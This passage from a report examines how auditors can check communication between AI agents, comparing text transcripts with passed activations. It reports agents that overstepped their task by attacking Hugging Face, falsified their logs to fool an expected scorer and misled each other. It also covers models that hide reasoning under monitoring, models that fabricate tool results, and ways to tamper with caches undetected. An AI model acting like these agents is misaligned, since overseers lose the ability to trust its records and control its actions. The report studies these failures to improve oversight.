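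Two later papers support the finding on ordinary benchmarks. *Draft-KV* (2026) finds that existing methods can improve the receiver's accuracy while gaining little from correctly matched content, and that a stronger sender doesn't consistently help. *LatentLens* (2026) compares LatentMAS with the same arrangement of agents without the latent input. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 79.2 per cent without the latent input, 72.9 per cent with LatentMAS and 77.1 per cent as a single agent. LatentMAS did particularly badly at programming, where it more often produced code that would not run or that the software could not parse.

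### Smaller caches

If receivers use only a small part of a cache, senders should be able to leave out the rest. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* tests this with LatentMAS and Qwen3-4B. Each agent keeps the parts of its prompt's cache that its own latent steps attended to most and discards the others. It then adds a correction to the values it kept, computed from information found only in the discarded ones. It leaves the cache entries from the latent steps unchanged. The agents pass on only 10 to 20 per cent of the prompt's cache, which reduces the prompt data they relay by a factor of 4.7.

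Average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 65.2 per cent with the better of the two compressed versions and 65.4 with full caches. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compression lowered accuracy from 39.3 to 34.0 per cent, but on the programming test MBPP+ it raised accuracy from 58.2 to 59.7. Dropping all of the prompt's cache except the opening tokens raised accuracy on MBPP+ further, to 61.7 per cent, but lowered it on GSM8K from 89.0 to 82.2. The paper suggests that factual questions need the details of the prompt, and conjectures that the extra context is a distraction in programming.

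Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, went further with KITE, which sends the cache of a single layer. They chose the layer by measuring how closely the receiver's hidden states with that layer alone matched those with the full cache. With Qwen3-4B, KITE cut the volume of data sent by a factor of 36 and raised accuracy on all seven benchmarks, for example from 36.8 to 48.9 per cent on GPQA. Sending more layers generally made the results worse. *LatCom* (2026), which compresses the messages of several agents into a fixed number of vectors, also slightly outperformed full LatentMAS on average.

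KITE's gains over text are much less clear. Agents that wrote to each other scored 51.0 per cent on GPQA, and with Qwen3-4B they beat KITE on four of the seven benchmarks. KITE seems to send less data than text only because its developers count each token of text as a full embedding. On ARC-Challenge, the text agents wrote about 2,000 tokens per question, which would fit in about four kilobytes, while KITE's single-layer cache would take about six megabytes at 16 bits per number.

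These results show that a larger activation message isn't always better, but not that a small part of the cache contains everything useful. If the receiver can answer the question without the sender, discarding most of the message will do little harm whatever it contained. A test with facts that only the sender has can rule out this explanation. Cheng and colleagues ran such a test on their version of KVComm, which sent 11 of 36 layers. The receiver got about 32 per cent of the answers right, compared with 23 per cent when the cache came from another question and 100 per cent with LatentMAS's full cache. KITE's single layer might do better, because KVComm chooses its layers by a different rule and was also much weaker than KITE on ordinary benchmarks. Every agent read the question in KITE's own tests, so they don't show whether one layer could convey to the dispatcher that robot B needs 4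 minutes.

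## What a transcript shows an auditor

To learn whether a model used the cache it received, Zhang and Emu had to run it again with caches from other questions. If the agents had exchanged text, the researchers could at least have started by reading it. This is the main argument for text when somebody may later have to explain what a group of agents did. The agents leave a transcript, and an auditor can read it to establish what they conveyed to one another and why they acted as they did. The argument works only if four conditions hold:

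- The record is complete.
- Its words carry their ordinary meaning.
- The words reflect what moved the agent that wrote them.
- Someone can review the volume of text.

The six messages about parcel 17 easily meet every condition but the third, if the fleet's owner keeps the messages. The conditions are harder to meet when there are many agents, when they share a lot of context, or when they have a reason to mislead whoever reads the record. All three were true of the agents that built an unsanctioned message board at OpenAI in July 2026.

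### The record of the July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. On 8 July, some agents with impossible tasks started the board in a shared package cache. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

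Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies on a copy of the board, which is a transcript in the usual sense, and about 1,300 agent logs, each containing the actions and written reasoning of a single agent.

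With both records, METR could follow influence from one agent to the next. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a restricted dataset, and asked the board for consent. A second agent reasoned that the email would be social engineering and vetoed it. The first then wrote that the veto was clear and that it should not send the email. METR could also show that one coordinator had sent about 10 per cent of all assignments during its active periods, and that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work originating from that coordinator.

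A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. It suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs, but it did not examine the ends of those logs. METR had agreed with OpenAI not to cover some matters, such as how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so these omissions can't be used to judge the quality of the record.

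### Is the record complete?

OpenAI chose the first 285 or so agent logs by searching for terms related to the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to a log. OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search. It then supplied about 1,200 logs using a simpler rule, selecting runs that mentioned the board's location.

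METR repeated the test with the larger set and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had written them and six more to a particular agent, leaving one unexplained. It concluded that the agents in its logs had produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, but that the logs contained only a bit over 90 per cent of it. Some logs broke off early, and others had lost a stretch when the agent's machine reset to an earlier state. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending.

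The first set of logs was incomplete, and METR learned only from the larger set that agents had falsified parts of their own logs. It also learned from the larger set that PHASEONE, which it had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent. An auditor who read only the first set could have written a coherent account that was wrong on both points.

At least 96 of the logs, or about 7 per cent, contain falsified actions. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, easily spotted tests of this kind. It can't rule out more skilful falsifications, although it would expect to have seen some intermediate attempts as well. The agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected a scorer to search their logs for cheating, so they looked for ways to make the logs look honest. OpenAI didn't run such a check,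 but expecting one was enough to make the agents tamper with the logs, which is a problem for anyone who relies on transcripts as a safeguard.

The copy of the board leaves out a small minority of the agents' communication, which took place elsewhere, for example through files on outside services. It may also be missing deleted messages. Agents tried to delete or edit messages, and METR saw no attempt succeed. But by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained administrator rights that would probably have made deletion feasible.

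Names on the board were also unreliable, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted reaction. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, and by the end of that day 19 agents had signed 429 messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The record is still useful despite these gaps. A message can leave traces in the sender's log, the channel and the receiver's log. An auditor who has all three can use each to find gaps in the others, as METR did with its random samples, and can estimate how much is missing. In this incident, a single company held all three and was willing to share them, but assembling a nearly complete set still took three visits.

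Auditing is harder when the agents belong to several organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, warns that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. It distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments without any central authority. A single organisation can reach every agent, and so collect every log, only in the first kind of system.

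If the dispatcher's model and the courier's model interpret "I can take this by Friday" differently, the shared transcript still contains only that sentence and the answer "Yes, please". Each interpretation is in a separate log, and the logs belong to different companies. A legal duty to keep logs could ensure that both exist, but the auditor would still need access to them. The protocols help only a little. A2A has an extension that labels related requests so that they can be matched across systems, but Kang and Diponegoro found no tamper-evident log in either A2A or MCP.

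### Do the words keep their ordinary meaning?

The best-known case of agents drifting away from English comes from a negotiation experiment at Facebook. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents on several thousand conversations in which two people divided books, hats and balls that each valued differently. They then had the agents bargain with each other and rewarded them according to the items they obtained. When both agents learned, their messages diverged from human language. In one exchange that newspapers printed, an agent wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me". Nothing in the reward favoured English, so training did not keep the agents to it. To counter this, the researchers let only one agent learn while its partner continued to talk like the people in the original conversations.

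These were small networks that had learned English only from the negotiations themselves. The agents of July 2026 could write perfectly good English, but the messages on their board were still hard to understand. The first one on the main board read:

```
zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA
```

The sender's log shows what the message meant. The agent had concluded that its task was impossible, because no other part of the program used, or "consumed", the output of the flaw it had to exploit. A human reader lacks the context that the agents shared. METR notes that other agents often understood such messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or a similar model working on similar tasks.

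Some ordinary words also took on special meanings. A "poisoned" agent, for example, was one that had seen the answer to its own task in a way that it expected the scorer to punish. METR could work out most of this vocabulary from the logs, but it doesn't know what one agent meant by "binding a forge". Agents also copied habits from each other. One agent set up a directory as its inbox because the main list of messages had become too long, and hours later another agent looked at an inbox like this and copied the idea.

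The agents' messages were still easy to sort by type, however, because many began with labels such as ASK, ANSWER, OFFER, ASSIGN and VETO. These labels work much like FIPA's performatives, although no standards body had defined them. METR used simple text searches to count about 19,000 questions or requests and 37,000 items of information or ideas. It was harder to determine what the messages were about. METR had a language model classify them using context from the logs, but the model could not reliably tell messages about deceiving the scorer from messages about falsifying logs, so METR combined the two categories.

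A clear label can also mislead. One agent announced a risky step and said it would go ahead unless another agent vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. An auditor who saw the announcement and no veto might conclude that the group had consented, though probably no other agent had read the message in time.

One failure of multi-agent systems that Reid and colleagues list is communication that drifts until humans can no longer understand it. Designers can test for this by giving a sample of messages to a model that is built differently and lacks the agents' shared history. If that model acts on the messages as the intended receivers did, outsiders can still understand them. A message like the one above would probably fail this test. The test works less well against deliberate concealment, because a model can hide a second meaning in text that reads normally.

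### Do the stated reasons move the agent?

Lewis and colleagues also found that their agents sometimes pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to them, so they could later give it up as a concession. An auditor who read "I'd like the hat" would understand the words and still be wrong about what the agent wanted. Competing agents have an obvious reason to shape their messages to influence the recipient.

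Auditors therefore often look at a model's written reasoning instead, which is the text it produces before it answers or acts. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by adding a hint about the answer to a question. When the hint led a model to change its answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, a reader would have found a plausible argument for the answer but no mention of the hint.

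This result may be too pessimistic for longer tasks. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it can't easily plan elaborate cheating without working it out in text. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had one model look for cheating by another on programming tasks. It caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the monitored model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without revealing the intention. Written reasoning is therefore most useful as evidence when developers don't train models to make it look good.

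The July agents fit this pattern. They worked hard to falsify their recorded actions, but METR's search found no evidence that they manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer. METR suggests that they may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. Many agents wrote openly that they were exceeding their task. One reasoned: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." This is strong evidence that these agents recognised the attack was out of scope, since it is hard to see why an agent would write this if the point had played no part in its reasoning.

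The record is a less reliable guide to why they joined. METR had a model tag the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model tagged 97 with an interest in the scorer, 89 with an interest in solutions or in other agents' runs, 25 with an assignment from another agent and 21 with a wish to help the others. METR didn't have time to inspect the tags closely. Even if the tags are all correct, most agents gave more than one reason, and the record doesn't show which one led them to join.

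One agent promised to risk its own task in an experiment for the group, then tried to delay. When another agent urged it to keep its promise, the first agent agreed, writing that fairness was a reason to go ahead. The transcript shows both the promise and the delay, which is why commitments are easier to audit than motives. But the first agent also wrote that its chances were already poor, so it might have agreed without the reminder.

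An investigator could tell these explanations apart by running the agent again without the reminder. METR could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. A rerun would also not explain where the behaviour came from. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs, work that could take weeks or months.

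Future records may also reveal less about models' reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. Reid and colleagues warn more generally that some methods of oversight depend on properties of current models that may not last. If models reason less openly, an auditor could have a complete log in plain English and still learn little about why the models acted as they did.

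Many auditors won't have any reasoning to read, because A2A agents can keep their internals private. An auditor can tell from the shared record what the courier's agent offered, but not whether it ever expected to deliver on time.

### Can anyone review the volume?

At 30 seconds per message, one person would need about 13 working weeks to read the roughly 63,000 non-file messages on the board. The logs are far longer, often many millions of tokens each. Even if each were only one million tokens, reading all 1,300 would take more than 30 working years.

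METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents searched the logs for twelve kinds of behaviour and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself difficult to check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of logs. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose log they were reading. In one case, the agent in the log had disguised a malicious change to a program as a harmless diagnostic, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

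About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model as these reviewers, so METR had to consider whether the reviewers might cover for those agents. METR noticed no lies but isn't confident it would have noticed them. Using a different company's model for at least part of the review would have reduced this risk, although that model would have made mistakes too.

Counts that depend on a reviewer's judgement are especially uncertain. By a strict definition, at least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying their logs, while looser definitions gave about 50 per cent. The number of agents that posted on the board is much more reliable, because a text search can establish it.

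METR believes that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its reviewers' errors, but it could not have examined the incident in the time available without those reviewers. An auditor therefore needs to know how accurate such a review is, and can estimate this by checking a sample by hand. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) shows how this can work with less time pressure.

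Cemri and colleagues studied systems in which several language models work together on tasks such as programming. Human experts first read about 150 transcripts, which averaged more than 15,000 lines, and developed a list of failures from what they saw. Annotators then applied the list to further transcripts independently, compared their results and revised the definitions until they agreed. The final list has 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

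- faults in the design of the system, such as an agent that ignores its role or doesn't know when to stop
- faults between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring what another agent said
- faults in checking the result, such as approving a program that doesn't work

The annotators scored 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A language model applying the same definitions scored 0.77 against the human experts. This is good enough to show which failures are common across hundreds of transcripts, but not to settle a dispute about a single one.

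In one of the paper's examples, the agent in charge told another agent to log in with an email address. The second agent then read in a manual that it had to use a phone number, but it used the email address without mentioning what it had read, and the login failed. An auditor can identify this as withheld information because the record contains both the manual and the messages. With the messages alone, it would look like an ordinary failed login.

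The transcripts show where the work went wrong but not what would have prevented it. The agent may have lacked an instruction to report such problems, or the model may have been too weak to notice the contradiction. To find out, Cemri and colleagues had to change the instructions and the way the agents worked together, then run the systems again. The changes improved the results, but many of the failures remained.

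Auditing their systems also involved few of the difficulties of the July incident. The agents worked for a single owner, wrote fairly ordinary English and had no reason to falsify anything, so most of the effort could go into deciding what counted as a failure.

Reviewers also have to be quick if they want to stop agents rather than just explain what they did. The agents used their main board for about two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so the messages could in principle have served as a warning. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI plans to invest more in monitoring its models' written reasoning so that it can respond faster. Such a monitor would have less time than METR's reviewers had, and people would have less opportunity to correct its mistakes.

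### Questions for the owner of three robots

Suppose that the dispatcher in the parcel example is a language model. It received bids of 7, 4 and 9 minutes, wrote "B is fastest, so I'll send B" in its log, and sent B. The fleet's owner can put several questions to the record the next day:

| Question | Answer from the record | What the owner would need to be sure |
|---|---|---|
| What did B tell the dispatcher? | that it needed 4 minutes | proof that B sent the message |
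| Did B do what it had agreed to do? | yes, by its own report | the customer's confirmation |
| Did the dispatcher have all three bids when it chose? | yes, if its log includes what it read | a log that nobody has altered |
| Did the robots make any other arrangement? | none that appears | records of every other channel they could use |
| Did the dispatcher choose B because of its bid? | it wrote that it did | a rerun with different bids |

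A transcript is most useful for the first three questions, which concern what agents said, what they had received and whether their later actions matched their words. The owner can point to an answer for each, and a second record can confirm it. The fourth is much harder because answering it requires showing that something didn't happen. METR could show that agents had communicated outside the main board by finding a few examples, but no number of examples could have shown that they used no further channels.

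To answer the last question, the owner can rerun the dispatcher's model, if they still have it, several times on the transcript's messages with B's bid changed from 4 to 8 minutes. If the dispatcher now sends A, which bid 7, the bid mattered. If it still sends B, the reason given in its log was wrong or incomplete. This test doesn't require white-box access to the model, because the owner only changes one number in a message.

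## What can be audited when agents pass activations

If robot B had sent the dispatcher a key-value cache instead of a bid, the fleet's owner could not have changed the 4 to an 8 and rerun the choice, because no single number in the cache means "4 minutes". Like a transcript, a record of activations must be complete, intelligible, faithful to what influenced the agents' decisions, and small enough to review. An owner can usually make the record complete by paying for storage, but the other three conditions depend on tools that still make many mistakes.

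### Storage and replay

Attention in each layer runs through several heads in parallel, and the cache stores keys and values by head. Qwen3-8B stores one key and one value per token for each of 8 heads in each of 36 layers. Each of these vectors has 128 numbers of 2 bytes:

```
2 vectors × 128 numbers × 8 heads × 36 layers × 2 bytes
    = 147,456 bytes per token
```

This is where the earlier figure of 147 megabytes for 1,000 tokens comes from. The same message takes up about 4 kilobytes as text. *KVMARK* gives the same number of layers and heads, and the same vector length, for the smaller Qwen3-4B. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) measured an average cache size of 279 megabytes per question for each model, which is equivalent to about 1,900 tokens.

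A log of one million tokens would need 147 gigabytes, and the 1,300 logs that METR examined after the July 2026 incident would need at least 190 terabytes. A large AI company could afford this, but few would store so much by default. Even Brito and Baquero, who studied cache tampering, kept only descriptions of the caches from their earlier attack runs.

The owner could instead store what B read and recompute the cache on request. B's weights and input determine the cache almost completely, although different chips may round numbers slightly differently. The owner would also have to store any words B sampled.

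Both approaches require the exact version of the model. Without B's weights, the owner cannot recompute the cache. Using a stored cache also requires the original weights, because its numbers affect a receiver only through the layers that process them. After an update, the same numbers could lead to a different choice. Liu lists versioning as one difficulty with such channels. People can read a transcript long after a company has retired the model that wrote it. OpenAI, for example, had retired the model behind most of the July agents.

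An auditor without the original model might try to translate its activations for another one. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained networks to do this for three pairs of models from different developers. Software could match a translated vector to the right question out of 20 in 45 to 50 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent by guessing. But when he inserted the vectors into the second model as it wrote, its text moved towards the right question in only one of the three pairs, and in 7 of 30 trials for that pair. Two versions of one model are presumably much more alike, but the auditor would have to show that they are alike enough.

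### From vectors to words

The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier that an auditor trains on activations whose content is already known. To find out whether B's hidden state represents being at the depot, the auditor could run B's model on several hundred texts, half of which place the robot there. The auditor then fits a weight *w* for each number *h* in the hidden state, so that the score is high for the depot texts and low for the others:

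```
score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + constant
```

A probe takes little compute and can be accurate, but it detects only what the auditor thought to look for, so it would miss a side deal between two robots if nobody suspected one.

Sparse autoencoders don't need a question in advance. They are designed for the fact that models seem to represent more features than a vector has dimensions, so the features overlap and each number contributes to many of them (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each hidden state from just a few, for example 0.8 of one direction plus 0.5 of another. Someone then has to work out what each direction stands for, usually from the texts that activate it most. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues point out that this can be difficult and that the dictionary can have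 unpredictable gaps (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

Other tools turn activations into sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, the other model had learned to give hints about the word "tree" without using it, and the oracle's answers revealed both that it was playing a hinting game and that the word was "tree". An auditor could ask an oracle how many minutes B needs.

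*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an activation oracle may just reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that. This makes it hard to show that the oracle has detected anything about the model's own reasoning. The problem would matter less to an auditor who lacks the sender's text, since a reconstruction of what B had read would be useful to them.

If both agents run the same model, the auditor can give the cache to a fresh copy of that model and ask it a question, without needing a trained oracle. In Cheng and colleagues' test with made-up names, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly this way. But the auditor has to know what to ask, and a model's answers may not include everything its activations contain.

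Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produce an explanation without any question. They consist of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a few paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation.
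3. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the reconstructed activations on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the explanations of its activations mentioned Russian well before the first Russian word. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, which paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

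None of these tools can read every kind of activation message without modification. The autoencoders take hidden states as input, but a cache contains the keys and values that the model computed from those states. An auditor of LatentMAS would have to save the hidden states separately or train a new reader for caches, and the error rates below might not apply to the new reader.

### How often the explanations are wrong

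Explanations from natural language autoencoders often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these details usually fit the text's general theme. If a text mentions a dynasty, for example, the explanation may name a king who doesn't appear in it. Claims that recur in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

The training method does little to prevent such errors. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that a good reconstruction shows only that the explanation contains enough information to regenerate the activation. Naming the wrong king may barely worsen the reconstruction if the reconstructor mostly relies on the dynasty. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the rate of false claims doesn't fall with training, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026)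 finds that unsupported details become more common even as the explanations get better at predicting behaviour.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests how well the reconstructor in one published autoencoder can detect errors in explanations of activations. The reconstructor turned two texts into vectors, and the test checked which vector was closer to the real activation. The activation's own explanation produced the closer vector in all 320 comparisons with a text describing a different conversation. Against a copy of the explanation with one false claim added, the original produced the closer vector only 60.2 per cent of the time, which is not clearly better than chance with 35 cases.

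This kind of check could distinguish an explanation about a delivery robot from one about a recipe, but perhaps not "needs 4 minutes" from "needs 9 minutes". Denamganaï considers the check a best case because it compares the reconstructor's output with the real activation, which a human reader never sees. But he assumes the original explanations are true, and some of the claims he changed may already have been false, which would push the result towards chance.

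Further training can reduce false claims in the explanations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate, but using the same rewards and penalties throughout training made the explanations vague.

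Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether explanations reveal things that a model can't or won't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. It was usually more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B. An auditor with a strong model and a transcript may therefore learn as much as one with a weaker model's activations.

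### What a vector contains and what it causes

Even a correct explanation shows only what a vector contains. The caches that reach the dispatcher may well contain C's driving time of 9 minutes, but the dispatcher may ignore it. To show that some content caused a decision, an auditor has to change the content and see whether the decision changes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanation at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation to mention a mouse throughout, turned both versions into vectors with the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". However,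 the edit worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd sentences, so a failed edit is weak evidence that the content played no part.

The fleet's owner can run a simpler test, adapted from the rerun used for written bids. The owner changes B's driving time in the text that B's model read, computes a new cache, and reruns the dispatcher with it. This requires both models and B's complete input, whereas the test for a written bid required only the dispatcher's model.

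Brito and Baquero divided the evidence for each question among several agents, called specialists, which sent their caches to a coordinator. They then tested the caches' influence by removing whole caches. Of the coordinator's 21 correct answers, 10 became wrong when one particular specialist was missing. With short written statements instead of caches, 7 of 16 did. This is evidence that single caches matter, but not that particular facts in them do, because removing a cache also changes the coordinator's input in other ways. In a separate run, discarding one specialist's cache for every question left overall accuracy unchanged at 33.8 per cent.

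Reading activations doesn't seem to be a good substitute for such reruns. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed, then had another model try to predict this from the explanation. Neither longer training nor their improved autoencoder made the predictions better. In another study they cite, several methods of reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. A model's activations on one prompt may contain little information about what it would have done with another.

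### Dishonest agents and altered caches

Someone who prefers activations could reply that they are at least harder to falsify than words:

1. An agent can write any sentence, whether or not it matches the agent's reasoning.
2. An agent's hidden states are a by-product of its computation, and nobody has trained it to make them look innocent.
3. An auditor who can read the hidden states is therefore harder to deceive.

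Some evidence suggests that explanations of a model's activations can reveal things a transcript leaves out. According to Bazzani and Mossing, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview broke through an access restriction and then removed the traces, and explanations of its activations described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. In their own tests, they gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. When it invented a result without admitting it, a transcript would have shown only that result, but the explanations sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records".

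However, a dishonest agent can mislead another agent without controlling its own hidden states. Brito and Baquero instructed one specialist per question to support a particular wrong answer. The coordinator chose that answer for 27 of 65 questions, and its accuracy fell from 32.3 to 23.1 per cent, although with so few questions the drop could be chance. A comparable attack on the text version didn't lower accuracy. The specialist's cache presumably contained entries for its dishonest instructions, so a good reader might have exposed the dishonesty, but Brito and Baquero didn't test one.

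A verifier that read the short statement each specialist sent along with its cache rejected 33 of the 65 dishonest specialists in a test, but also 89 of the 188 honest ones. It did little better than rejecting half of them at random.

Anyone who can write to a cache can also alter its numbers directly. The numbers are then no longer a by-product of the sender's computation, so premise 2 fails. When Brito and Baquero replaced part of one specialist's cache with random numbers, the coordinator got every question wrong, while the specialist's written statement still looked normal. A filter for unusually large numbers caught all 65 of these changes without rejecting any unaltered caches. But it caught none of the 65 changes they tuned to mislead the coordinator while keeping the numbers at a normal size, and these lowered accuracy to 7.7 per cent. At a threshold that wrongly rejected 5 per cent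 of unaltered caches, the best simple statistic they tried found only 35 per cent of the altered ones.

The researchers could do serious harm without setting off the filter only if they had access to the coordinator's weights for each question. Changes that escaped the filter without such access did much less harm. Activations may therefore be harder for the agent itself to falsify, but anyone with access to the cache can easily corrupt them, and a human reader cannot detect it.

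### Seals and watermarks

Ordinary cryptography can detect changes to a cache after it leaves the sender. Brito and Baquero used a standard method called HMAC, in which the sender combines the data with a secret key to compute a short code. The receiver repeats the calculation with the same key, and if anyone has changed even one number, the codes won't match. The code also covers the sender's identity, the session, the model and the written statement, so nobody can attach a genuine cache to a different statement without being detected.

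The check accepted all 774 unaltered records and rejected all 295 altered ones. Most of this test used stored descriptions because the caches were gone, but the check also caught a change to a single value in separate tests on real cache data. The code can't show that the contents are trustworthy, because a specialist that corrupts its own cache before computing the code will still pass the check.

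*KVMARK* proposes a watermark in the cached vectors to close part of this gap. A secret key selects 16 of the 128 positions in each vector and assigns each a plus or minus sign, and software adds or subtracts a small amount accordingly. To check a cache, someone with the key multiplies the numbers at those positions by their signs and averages the results, which mostly cancels out the model's own values and leaves the mark. The mark had no measurable effect on accuracy. The threshold for accepting a cache was 0.01. Intact caches scored about 0.31, and caches checked with a wrong key never scored above 0.012.

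The paper's results do not support its claim that the mark is fragile, meaning that any change large enough to harm the receiver's reasoning should also disrupt the mark. Random noise in the stored values reduced accuracy in school maths from 92.4 per cent to zero, but the caches still scored 0.291 and would have been accepted. A more targeted change cut accuracy to 1.4 per cent but lowered the score only from 0.307 to 0.302, less than the normal variation between intact caches. The 100 per cent detection reported for these tests means only that the software still found the mark.

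*KVMARK* could identify which layers had changed by comparing scores for 500 caches before and after the attack. An auditor who had the original caches could find the differences without a watermark.

The mark works better as evidence of where a cache came from. When the key also depended on the question, only 1 of 500 attempts by an attacker to reuse an old cache for a new question passed. The mark can also expose an agent that ignores its input. In LatentMAS, each agent adds entries to the cache it received, so the planner's mark should still be there when the cache reaches the last agent. When the critic replaced the planner's cache with its own, the planner's mark was missing in 497 of 500 cases. An ordinary code for each handover would not reveal this, because the critic's new cache would have a valid code.

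The watermark depends on the position of each token, so compressing a cache or dropping entries causes false alarms. Methods that shrink activation messages would therefore interfere with it.

### Reviewing the volume

Turning activations into text gives the reviewer more to read. A natural language autoencoder writes an explanation for each token, and the one in the rhyme example above is about 200 words long. At that length, a 1,000-token message would produce about 200,000 words from a single layer. Bazzani and Mossing consider that the method takes too much compute to use on every token of a long transcript.

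An auditor can average the activations of neighbouring tokens and explain only the average. In experiments, whether this worked depended on how widely the information was spread. Models with a secret word represented it mostly at the start of their reply, so averaging diluted it. When Qwen3-8B invented a result, signs of the invention appeared throughout the passage, and averaging helped until the window of averaged tokens became longer than the passage. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't choose the right window in advance and would have to try several.

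The choice of layer causes a similar problem. Some secret words were easier to recover from early layers than from layer 24, the layer the autoencoder was trained on. Bazzani and Mossing therefore built a version that reads 28 layers at once, and it recovered these words more often.

Software can also select messages for closer inspection. For example, *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for covert coordination. The monitor records each private vector with the action that followed it, flags unusual vectors, and checks whether blocking or replacing them changes the action.

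### Access when the agents belong to different companies

A company that runs all the agents can save their activations, train readers for them and keep old model versions. When the agents belong to different companies, an auditor's access depends on the models and on what each company agrees to disclose.

Suppose the dispatcher's company and the courier run the same open-weight model and have agreed to exchange caches. The dispatcher's company then has the weights and every cache it received, so it can probe the caches or question a fresh copy of the model about them. But it can't rerun the courier's agent with a different input, because it doesn't have the agent's prompt, which A2A allows the courier to keep private. An outside auditor would need the courier's cooperation to find out what produced a cache.

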